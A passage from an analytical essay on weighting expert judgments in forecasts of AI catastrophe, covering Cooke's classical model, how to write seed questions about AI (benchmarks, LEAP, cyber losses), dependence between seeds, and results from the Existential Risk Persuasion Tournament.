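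In 20 of the 49 panels, the average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three. Other measures, such as the panel's lowest score and the spread between experts, also differed from the shuffled results by far more than chance could explain.

Cooke and colleagues estimate that the random expert hypothesis might be true in about a fifth of panels. They get this figure by adding up the panels' p-values, which total 10.6. But p-values average 0.5 when the hypothesis is true, so a total of 10.6 is compatible with the hypothesis being true in as many as 21 panels, or about two-fifths.

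The test is good evidence that experts differ, but Cooke and colleagues also conclude from it that equal weights cannot be as good as performance weights. This does not follow, because real differences can be too small or too hard to measure to be worth using, as with the earlier pair of experts whose typical errors were 10 and 12 points. Similar seed questions can also make one mistake look like a lasting trait, since someone who misjudges the property market in one Dutch city may well misjudge it in three others.

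### The case for equal weights

Bolger and Rowe (2015) argued against unequal weights in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*. They objected to short seed tests and, as Williams and colleagues report, pointed out that estimating weights adds uncertainty that equal weights avoid. Cooke (2015) replied, in a paper with the same title, that they had ignored the large public record of how experts perform.

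Performance weights can beat equal weights if the analyst ranks the experts correctly often enough, even without proof that one expert is better than another. In simulations for *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013), an expert whose 90% ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time outscored a perfectly calibrated one in 14% of tests with ten seed questions and 24% of tests with five. Ten seed questions would therefore rank these two correctly often enough for performance weights to help in the earlier example of four experts, where the threshold was 75%. But these two experts differ greatly in calibration, and ten questions are much less reliable for ranking experts who are closer. In the public record that Cooke cites, performance weights do better than equal weights, though the short tests probably exaggerate the advantage.

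A possible compromise is to use performance weights without the cutoff that often gives one expert everything. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) tests this on simulated panels of eight experts, with 20 seeds to set the weights and 40 new questions to check them. The study scores the pools by a rule that differs from the one that sets the weights. For a stated percentile q at level τ and a true value x, the penalty is:

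Penalty = τ(x − q) if x ≥ q; (1 − τ)(q − x) if x < q

A 95% point that turns out too low is penalised 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same distance. Without the cutoff, performance weights reduced the average penalty by 13–19% compared with equal weights. With the optimised cutoff, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the gain was small or zero. The simulated experts were designed to differ in quality, so these results cannot show how much real experts differ. They suggest that noise in the weights matters most when the analyst discards most of the panel.

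The benefit of performance weights can depend on how missing forecasts are filled in. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) compared performance and equal weights for predictions of US COVID-19 cases and deaths, made by computer models and by people. With one method of filling in missing forecasts, performance weights improved the computer models' predictions of deaths but worsened the human forecasters' predictions. With another method, they improved the human forecasters' predictions and worsened the models'. Since the choice of method can reverse the result, the weights probably don't reflect a large and stable difference in skill.

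Performance weights are more useful when a panel includes some very poor experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used language models as the experts. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, but Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when some were unreliable. In Colson and Cooke's data on human panels, the best expert's calibration score was the strongest predictor of how well performance weights would do on new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.50. The number of experts and the number of seed questions were not significantly related to how well the weights did.

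Cooke also counts the selection of superforecasters as a form of performance weighting, since it gives everyone else a weight of zero. In the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), he adds that this method takes too much time and too many participants to use on scientific and engineering problems. Colson and Cooke note that the forecasting tournament had more than 3,000 participants, while each of their 33 panels had 4 to 21 experts.

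### What the tested panels had in common

The panels covered many subjects, including volcanoes, invasive fish, air-traffic control and the spread of disease from deer to humans. But they shared several features that an AI risk panel may lack.

| Feature | Colson and Cooke's 33 panels | A panel on AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | 4–21 | Easy to match |
| Number of seeds | 7–17 | Possible, using near-term questions about AI |
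| Subject of the seeds | The experts' own field | Possible, though AI research, security and forecasting are different fields |
| Form of the answers | Ranges for quantities | Often the probability of a single event |
| At least one expert with a calibration score above 0.05 | 26 of 33 panels | Unknown until the panel takes a test |
| Seeds closely related to the target | Usually possible, because related measurements exist | Very difficult, because no AI catastrophe has happened |

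How organisers question experts also matters. Cooke and colleagues recommend individual interviews, or supervised meetings after which each expert answers alone. They advise against sending a questionnaire to many people and hoping that enough reply, which is roughly how the big surveys of AI researchers work. An organiser could avoid this by using a smaller panel.

The relation between seeds and target is harder to fix. In the office-rent study, the seeds were rent indices for large Dutch cities and the targets were rents for particular buildings, so success on the seeds was plainly relevant. An AI panel estimating how many companies will suffer a certain kind of cyberattack in 2028 could come close to this by using figures for earlier years as seeds. A panel estimating the probability of human extinction by 2100 would have no earlier figures to use.

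Cooke and Goossens consider their method suitable only if related measurements exist and the people who need the answer accept that performance on them is relevant. Otherwise, they advise the analyst to pursue another goal, such as surveying the range of expert opinion or representing different interest groups equally on a panel. They also cite evidence that performance on almanac questions does not predict performance in an expert's own field, so a general-knowledge quiz would not replace those measurements.

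## How to build seed questions about AI

Researchers, companies and governments publish many figures about AI, such as test scores, prices, numbers of users and reports of attacks. An analyst can turn many of these into seed questions, but it is hard to find ones that draw on the same judgment as the target question and to word them so that every expert understands them the same way.

### Predictions and past facts

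Quigley and colleagues (2018), as summarised by Williams and colleagues, classify seed questions by time and by field. A seed is either a prediction or a *retrodiction*, which is an estimate of something in the past. It comes from either the same field as the target question (a domain seed) or a neighbouring one (an adjacent seed). Predictions are preferable to retrodictions, and domain seeds to adjacent ones, although good domain seeds can be harder to write.

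Suppose the target question is how much money US organisations will lose in 2028 to cyberattacks in which an AI system carries out most of the steps. A panel that meets in December 2026 could answer any of these seeds:

| | Domain: cybercrime | Adjacent: other uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The median ransom that hacked companies pay in early 2027 | The share of US work hours in which people use generative AI in mid-2027 |
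| Retrodiction | The number of ransomware complaints to the FBI in 2026 | The share of US adults who used AI for daily companionship in July 2025 |

The FBI question is almost as good as a prediction. The bureau usually publishes its yearly totals the following spring, so experts answering in December cannot look up the answer, and the analyst waits only a few months for it.

### Four requirements

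A good seed question has an unambiguous answer that experts don't remember and can't look up, so they have to estimate it. Estimating it takes a skill similar to the one the target question needs.

| Requirement | Question that passes | Question that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, not recall | Given 19 AI agents' success rates on a hacking test, what was the twentieth agent's? | What was the best AI score on the FrontierMath test in April 2025? |
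| Unambiguous answer | What will be the best score that Epoch AI reports on a fixed set of FrontierMath problems by 1 January 2028? | How much lesson time will pupils spend using AI teaching tools? |
| No looking it up | How many paid rides a week will the robotaxi company Waymo report in April 2027? | How many did it report in April 2025? (asked in an online form) |
| Similar skill | How much money will victims of internet crime report losing in 2026? | Which company made the model that leads a coding test? |

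FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of unpublished, very hard mathematics problems, and the best score in April 2025 was 19%. Someone who remembers that score can answer "18 to 20" and earn top marks for a narrow, correct range without judging any uncertainty. An employee of an AI company may already know a score that the company will announce next month, so a question that most of the panel must forecast can test only that person's memory. The analyst can leave out that person's answer or avoid questions about scores that a panel member's employer controls.

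Ambiguity is harder to spot, even for careful question writers. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI teaching tools from their analysis because so many people misunderstood it. In another question, they told experts that generative AI was assisting about 2% of US work hours, based on an early version of a study, but a later version put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%. An expert who correctly foresaw a doubling might have answered 4% and looked badly wrong. A seed question should specify which version of a statistic will determine the correct answer.

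Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, found a similar problem when panels of language models answered questions from a human study of ransomware. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The question was about the payment by victims who pay, but most of the model panelists started from $165,000, the average over all victims. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, one model's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Without the rewording, an analyst could have mistaken a misreading of the question for poor judgment.

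A question can also have a clear answer but test the wrong thing. Murphy and colleagues asked experts what percentage of their panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which they described as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" thinks there is almost no chance that most of them will. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after readers pointed out the error. As a seed, such a question would test how well experts predict their colleagues' opinions.

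The analyst has to supervise experts while they answer seed questions about past facts, so they can't look up the answers. Questions about future events don't need supervision, but an expert can still copy a forecast from a prediction website or ask an AI model. The simplest rule is to allow the same tools for the seed questions as for the target questions. The score then measures how well the expert forecasts with those tools, which is what the panel needs to know.

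The last requirement, similarity of skill, depends most on the analyst's judgment. For the cybercrime target, experts must give a range for an amount of money that could be very large and that depends on criminals and defenders as well as on AI. Estimating last year's reported losses takes some of the same skills, unlike knowing which company leads a coding test.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

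The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the most obvious source of ready-made seed questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the panel monthly since June 2025. Murphy and colleagues describe 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy, and the institute also surveys superforecasters and the public. Members forecast before the answers exist, so they can't look them up, and an analyst can later weight members by how well their forecasts scored.

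For many quantities, members give the values they think the answer has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Cooke's calibration score also works with these points, since a quarter of the true values should fall into each of the four bins they form. However, these points give even less information about extreme outcomes than the usual 5% and 95% points.

Few of the early questions are due yet. The first deadline for the FrontierMath question was 1 January 2026. The questions on robotaxi trips, AI-discovered drugs and private investment in AI have 2027 as their earliest date, and the one on jobs has January 2028.

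One LEAP question has been answered early. It asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of these seven mathematics problems, and only one had been solved when the experts answered. The median expert gave a 60% chance for 2040, while a quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Bazir's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* gives the panel's figure for 2030 as 20%.

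Two of the Millennium Prize problems were solved with AI in autumn 2026. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. OpenAI announced on 8 September that they had solved it. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He had found it with the company's AI.

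Whether LEAP's question has now resolved "yes" depends on two conditions. There must be a credible report from the Clay Institute that AI, or people who testify to substantial help from AI, found a solution, and most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians must agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. Without a credible report, the question resolves "no". According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute wants mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it before it awards the prize, and does not consider a computer's check enough.

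The institute's rules also require two years to pass after publication, so it could not award a prize before late 2028. The question requires only a report of a solution, so "yes" is the more natural reading for 2027, though the answer would be "no" if LEAP waited for the prize. A forecaster had already called the phrase about substantial assistance "highly subjective" in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

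Other wordings lead to different answers. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) counts only an AI that operates independently and whose proof appears in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge's proof would not count, because he worked on it with the AI. The median forecast was December 2035. Isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), also on Metaculus, stood at 38% around November 2025. For that question, the Riemann hypothesis doesn't matter, because the Navier–Stokes solution came first.

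If the answer to LEAP's question is "yes" for 2027, it is also "yes" for 2030 and 2040. An analyst who counted the three dates as three seeds would reward the optimists three times for a single event. On the 2040 version alone, that one event would give an expert who said 81% a Brier score of 0.04 and an expert who said 30% a score of 0.49.

Early answers also bias the set toward "yes". A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve "yes" in 2026, but it cannot resolve "no" until 2040. If an analyst collects every long-range question that already has an answer, all of the answers will be "yes", and someone who gives a 95% chance to every possible breakthrough will look like an excellent forecaster. The remedy is to choose questions by deadline. A question belongs in the set only once its deadline has passed, whatever the answer and even if the event happened years earlier.

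### Other questions with known answers

By late 2026, analysts had many other figures to draw on:

| Kind of question | Examples | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 73 published success rates on three hacking tests | Scores tend to rise together |
| Compute and cost | Private investment in AI in 2024 ($130 billion); AI's share of US electricity (about 1%) | Companies disclose little, so many figures are estimates |
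| Adoption | US adults who used AI for companionship every day in July 2025 (6%); robotaxis' share of US ride-hailing trips (about 0.27%) | Results depend on definitions and survey wording |
| Incidents | Ransomware complaints, breaches of health records, software flaws that attackers have exploited | Better reporting can look like more attacks |
| Policy | How many US states have passed a certain kind of AI law | Most outcomes are yes-or-no, with few similar cases |
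| LEAP | The best FrontierMath score by 1 January 2026 | Most deadlines are in 2027 or later |

Published values like these are often less precise than they look. The LEAP team calculated the robotaxi figure by dividing Waymo's roughly 36,000 daily rides in April 2025 by an estimated 13.6 million daily rides across the industry in 2024. A seed question based on this figure should state the method and the dates, or instead ask for something Waymo itself reports, such as its number of paid rides.

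The values in the table are public, so an analyst would usually ask about the next published value of each one. Policy questions take the most rewriting, because the classical model needs quantities. For example, "Will Congress pass this bill by June?" could become "How many states will have passed a law of this kind by June?"

### Questions that would change a long-run forecast

The analyst needs a way to decide which of the many available figures are relevant. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried ranking near-term questions by how much their answers would change a forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100.

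Interviewers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for their probability of extinction, and then for events in the coming decades that would change it. Most interviews lasted about an hour. Each event became a node in a *conditional tree*, along with the probability of extinction the interviewee would give if it happened.

A team then turned these ideas into 75 precise questions, comparing several wordings for each idea. They looked for wordings that could resolve "yes" when the event the interviewee had in mind had not happened, or "no" when it had. They considered how practical each question would be to resolve and how much effort forecasters would need to answer it. They adjusted thresholds so that neither answer was almost certain. These steps would be just as useful for writing seed questions.

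Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecasts of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate each question's *value of information*, which they also expressed as the share of uncertainty about extinction that answering the question should remove.

A simple version of this calculation uses the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a probability p, and an event has a probability q. If the event happens, the forecaster's probability of extinction becomes a, and if it doesn't, b. The share of the expected Brier score that the answer removes is:

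Share = [q(a − p)² + (1 − q)(b − p)²] ÷ [p(1 − p)]

For a forecaster who starts at 5%, three events might compare as follows:

| Event | Chance of the event | Extinction forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious warning sign | 10% | 20% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Slightly better benchmark score | 50% | 6% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Nearly impossible disaster | 0.01% | 90% | 5.0% | 0.2% |

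A valuable question therefore needs an event that is reasonably likely and would also change the forecast considerably.

In McCaslin and colleagues' results, the best question, about whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual, removed 6.3% of the uncertainty. The next best, at 3.6%, was about AI systems depriving many people of rights or property, for example by freezing their assets for over a year. The researchers compared 13 of their questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The best of the popular questions removed only 0.3%. Among questions due by 2030, the researchers' questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

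These figures come from eight people, who had at most a minute for some of their forecasts. The interviewed experts were mostly very worried about AI and the superforecasters mostly sceptical, and the two groups valued somewhat different questions. Experts put more weight on whether researchers had aligned AI with human intentions, while superforecasters put more weight on concrete harm. An analyst who used only one group's ranking might choose seeds that suit that group, so starting with questions that both groups rank highly would be safer.

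A high value of information also doesn't make a question a good seed. Most of the top five are about dramatic events that will probably not happen soon, and rare events are a very slow way to tell good forecasters from bad. The third-ranked question is more promising because it is about revenue from deep learning, the technology behind modern AI. Revenue is a quantity, and an analyst can ask about it every year.

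A more basic problem is that the value of information measures how much an answer would change someone's mind about extinction, not how well that person judges uncertainty. Knowing AI revenue in 2030 might change everyone's forecast of extinction by the same amount, without showing whose forecast deserves more weight.

### Checkable stand-ins for cyber risk

Lorenz and Fritz wanted language models to estimate quantities such as the chance that criminals with an AI assistant would succeed in writing malware. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so they tested the models on a similar task with known answers.

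Lorenz and Fritz used three tests of AI agents' hacking ability. BountyBench covers ten agents on three types of task (finding, exploiting and fixing security flaws), Cybench covers 20 agents on 40 hacking puzzles, and CyberGym covers 23 agents on 1,507 known flaws. They hid one success rate at a time, and a panel of five personas, all simulated by the same model, estimated it from the other results and descriptions of the agents.

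| Test | Success rates to estimate | Average error, GPT-5.1 | Average error, Claude Opus 4.1 | Average error from guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 30 | 5.7 points | 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench | 20 | 4.5 points | 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym | 23 | 5.6 points | 4.9 points | 16.7 points |

To check what the estimates were based on, the researchers then hid the names of the agents and tests. On Cybench, the correlation between estimates and true values fell from 0.97 to −0.22, so the models had been using what they knew about the agents. That is legitimate if they reasoned from an agent's general ability, but not if they remembered its score. The models are unlikely to have remembered scores on BountyBench and CyberGym, which came out after both models' training data ended.

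Human experts could answer the same kind of question by looking at a table of results with one missing and giving a 90% range for it. One published table can supply many seeds with almost no work. An analyst could replace the agents' names with descriptions of their abilities to keep the experts from recalling or looking up the scores.

The weakness is that the missing value usually falls within the range of the values shown. On CyberGym, the largest error was for the agent that outperformed every agent the panel could see. A forecast for 2028 is more like that case, because it has to go beyond the existing data. The language models also differed most from human experts on open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers, and most forecasts of harm need at least one such count.

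Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on these stand-ins as necessary for trusting a panel with the real question, but a panel that does well on them could still get the real question wrong. The same is true of any seed test, which suggests using stand-ins mainly to find experts who do very badly.

### Fifteen seeds on AI-enabled cyberattacks

For the target on US losses in 2028, an analyst can follow Murray and colleagues and divide the risk into parts: what AI can do, how many attacks take place, how well defenders respond, and how much each attack costs. A fifth part is how cheap and widespread AI tools are. The draft below has three seeds for each part. Experts would give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each seed in December 2026, and nearly all the answers should be available by the end of July 2027.

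| Part | Seed question |
|---|---|
| AI ability | 1. Highest published success rate on CyberGym by 30 June 2027 |
| | 2. Success rate of an unnamed agent on Cybench, given the other agents' results |
| | 3. Gap on Cybench between the best closed model and the best downloadable one on 30 June 2027 |
| Attacks | 4. Ransomware complaints to the FBI in 2026 |
| | 5. Flaws added to the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities from January to June 2027 |
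| | 6. Breaches affecting at least 500 people that US healthcare organisations report from January to March 2027 |
| Defence | 7. Median number of days that intruders went unnoticed in 2026, in the security firm Mandiant's annual report |
| | 8. Median number of days between a flaw's publication and its entry in the government catalogue, for the flaws in question 5 |
| | 9. Share of UK businesses with a formal plan for responding to cyberattacks, in the government's 2027 survey |
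| Damage | 10. Total losses reported to the FBI for all internet crime in 2026 |
| | 11. Median ransom payment from January to March 2027, as reported by the response firm Coveware |
| | 12. Share of ransomware victims who paid in the same period, from the same firm |
| Spread of AI | 13. Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, in the next survey of the kind LEAP uses |
| | 14. Share of data breaches in which attackers used AI, in IBM's 2027 report |
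| | 15. Lowest price of a model that solves at least half of the Cybench tasks on 30 June 2027 |

These questions still need full wording. Question 15, for example, must specify whether the price is for text the model reads or text it writes, and whether temporary discounts count. Question 1 needs a rule for scores that a company reports without outside checks. The analyst should also have a spare question for each part, in case a publisher changes its method or stops publishing.

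Question 14 is the closest to the target but has the least reliable answer, because victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. Question 9 has a much more reliable answer but is further from the target. A set of only close questions might have similar measurement problems, while a set of only well-measured questions could miss the role of AI altogether.

### How many seeds are enough

Williams and colleagues report Clemen's view that the classical model probably needs more than ten seed questions to perform well. They add that beyond some number, more seeds may not improve the result, and each one takes up the experts' time.

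Researchers can test language models with far more seed questions than human experts, who get tired. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, seven models answered difficult multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The researchers compared giving each model a separate weight for each subject, using a logarithmic score on the seed questions, with giving it a single weight based on the seeds from all subjects.

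| Weights | Accuracy with 5 seeds per subject | Accuracy with 50 seeds per subject |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each subject | 85.85% | 87.42% |
| One for all subjects | 86.52% | 86.78% |

One weight for all subjects worked better when there were few seeds, because it drew on more answers, but separate weights did better once each subject had plenty. Equal weights had an accuracy of 83.81% in the paper's main test, so even five seeds per subject were useful. A human panel with 15 seeds should therefore probably give each expert one overall weight, instead of separate weights for AI ability, attacks and damage based on three questions each.

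The models had an easier task than an AI risk panel would, since their seeds and targets came from the same set of exam questions. The researchers warn that the weights may not carry over to the targets if the seeds don't reflect them.

### When many seeds share one cause

A large number of seeds can also be misleading if the answers all depend on the pace of AI progress. Suppose an expert gives well-judged 90% ranges for 20 benchmark scores in 2027, and AI then improves faster than almost anyone expected. All 20 scores could land above the expert's 95% points. The classical model would treat these as 20 separate failures and give a calibration score near zero, although the expert misjudged only the pace of progress. Another expert who always expects rapid progress might do well on all 20 for that reason alone.

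*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* shows how to calculate the number of independent seeds that a dependent set is worth. It starts from how surprising each outcome is to the expert, meaning where the true value falls in the expert's own distribution. If every pair of surprises has the same correlation ρ, N seeds with the usual 5%, 50% and 95% points are worth:

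Effective number = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × f(ρ)], where f(ρ) ≈ 0.271ρ + 0.214ρ² + 0.150ρ³ + smaller terms

With a correlation of 0.5, f(ρ) is about 0.21, so 20 seeds are worth 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.21), or about 4.

| Correlation between surprises | Value of 20 seeds | Value of 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 26 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, eighty more benchmark questions add about as much evidence as one independent question. Varying the questions helps much more. If the surprises in the draft set have a correlation of 0.5 within each part and 0.1 between parts, its 15 seeds are worth about 8 independent ones, while 15 benchmark scores with a correlation of 0.5 would be worth about 4. These correlations are guesses, but the paper estimates the same quantity for three real studies: 21 seeds were worth about 11 in a study of political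 violence, 18 were worth about 13 in one of terrorism, and 20 were worth about 11 in one of oil and economic growth. Other reasonable assumptions gave values from about 8 to 15.

Well-calibrated experts are more likely to get low calibration scores when the scoring ignores dependence between seed questions. In simulations of the classical model with 20 seeds, 4% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 when the seeds were independent, and 25% did when the seeds were strongly dependent. With 100 strongly dependent seeds, the share rose to 68%. In 45 published studies, 75% of experts scored below 0.05, but the share would fall to 53% if the seeds were only as informative as half as many independent ones. Some of the experts' apparent overconfidence may therefore come from surprises that affected several seeds at once.

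Even so, correcting the scores did not improve the weights. The paper reports results for both kinds of score on the simulated panels described earlier (eight experts, 20 seeds and 40 new questions). The table shows the reduction in average penalty compared with equal weights, with strongly dependent seeds and no cutoff.

| Panel | Classical scores | Scores corrected for dependence |
|---|---|---|
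| Four of the eight experts miscalibrated | 17% | 14% |
| Two of the eight mildly miscalibrated | 19% | 17% |

The classical scores penalized all experts too heavily, and miscalibrated experts most. The correction rightly treated the evidence against the miscalibrated experts as weaker, and so gave them more weight. Losing some well-calibrated experts did little harm, because others with better information remained. An analyst may therefore not need the correction to weight experts, but does need it to tell an expert "you are overconfident" or to set a fixed pass mark.

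This result may not carry over to AI. In the simulation, the shared influence on the 40 new questions was independent of the shared influence on the seed questions. But the pace of AI progress in one year isn't independent of its pace in the next, since a surprisingly fast 2027 could well lead to a surprisingly fast 2028. Experts who did well on the seed questions because they expected rapid progress might keep doing well until progress slowed, whether or not they were well calibrated.

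An analyst can remove some of the shared surprise by choosing questions that depend less on the pace of progress. Question 3 in the draft is about the gap between two models, which may stay the same even if both improve quickly. Question 2 gives the experts the other agents' results, so they already know the general level of ability. But the pace of progress probably matters a great deal for losses in 2028, and a set of only such questions would not test how well experts judge it. The draft therefore also includes question 1, which depends heavily on that pace.

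Dependence between seed questions also affects tests of the weights. If an analyst splits 20 benchmark questions at random, both halves will contain the same surprise, so experts whose forecasts happened to fit it will do well on both. Keeping related questions together is better, for example by setting the weights with the seed questions about AI ability and damage and testing them on the rest. The paper recommends recording each seed question's region, period and type of quantity, which makes related questions easy to find.

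No method can fully separate bias from bad luck with a single set of outcomes. If an expert's forecasts for 2027 are all too low, the expert may always underestimate AI, or 2027 may have been an unusual year. Seeds from several years would help distinguish the two, and LEAP could eventually provide them because it collects forecasts of the same quantity at several dates.

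## Whether accuracy on near-term AI questions carries over to long-run risk

Even well-built seed questions can only help a panel on AI catastrophe if the people who answer them well are also better at judging the distant risk. The argument for weighting by near-term accuracy has three premises:

1. Forecasting accuracy is a stable trait, so people who are more accurate than others this year will probably be more accurate next year.
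2. Near-term questions about AI measure that trait.
3. The same trait makes people more accurate about events decades away.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the last premise is hard to test because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

Moderate doubts about each premise compound quickly because the correlations multiply. Suppose seed scores correlate at 0.7 with near-term skill and predict long-run skill only through near-term skill. The table uses the same formula as the earlier comparison of ratings and accuracy.

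| Correlation between near-term and long-run skill | Correlation between seed score and long-run skill | Chance that the higher scorer has more long-run skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 61% |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 54% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

Even if skill on near-term AI questions carried over perfectly to long-run risk, a seed test this good would barely reach the 75% that strongly unequal weights needed in the earlier four-expert example.

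### Whether forecasting skill lasts

The best evidence of lasting forecasting skill comes from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that first identified superforecasters. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, people who reached the top 2% typically stayed there. If the rankings had depended only on luck, only about one in fifty would have made the top 2% again.

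Some of this stability may have come from good working conditions. The best forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge and were more open-minded, but they also had training in probability, worked in teams and spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. If an expert answers 15 seed questions alone in an afternoon and then spends weeks discussing the target question with colleagues, the seed score may be a poor guide to the accuracy of the final answer.

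Superforecasters built their records mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put them alongside specialists in other fields, so it also tested whether their skill carries over to new subjects.

### The design of the XPT and its risk estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. A summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its table includes answers from 88 superforecasters, so the two numbers are probably swapped. The experts specialised in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

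*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of debate, and everyone submitted individual forecasts again. The institute paid for accuracy and for persuasive written explanations. For dates after 2030, it rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

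The table shows the median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction caused by AI. Catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
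| AI extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so an estimate may partly reflect a person's general outlook rather than a view of one technology.

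*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although the organisers paid people to share their best arguments.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Commenters on the institute's announcement, citing the full report, said that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. AI risk is a major concern in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Only about 30 AI experts answered, so a different recruitment method could have produced quite a different median.

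### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile.

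The superforecasters matched specialists on the specialists' own subjects, which supports the idea of a general forecasting skill. But the specialists were not chosen for their forecasting records, so subject knowledge may be another way to reach the same accuracy.

Individual participants did not beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone could do well on them just by expecting nothing unusual, even if they couldn't recognise the signs of a break in a trend. An AI catastrophe would be such a break, so a high score on these questions may not measure the skill needed to forecast one.

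Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups, so it helped much more than choosing the better group could have.

The two groups had equal overall scores but differed on AI. Progress on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad was much faster than either group expected, and it surprised the superforecasters more.

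| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI performs at gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

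If we treat these as yes-or-no events, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but both did much worse than someone who said 50% each time, who would have scored 0.25.

The superforecasters were closer than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts on these questions were presumably specialists in climate rather than AI, so their errors do not count against the AI experts.

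### How the choice of seeds changes the weights

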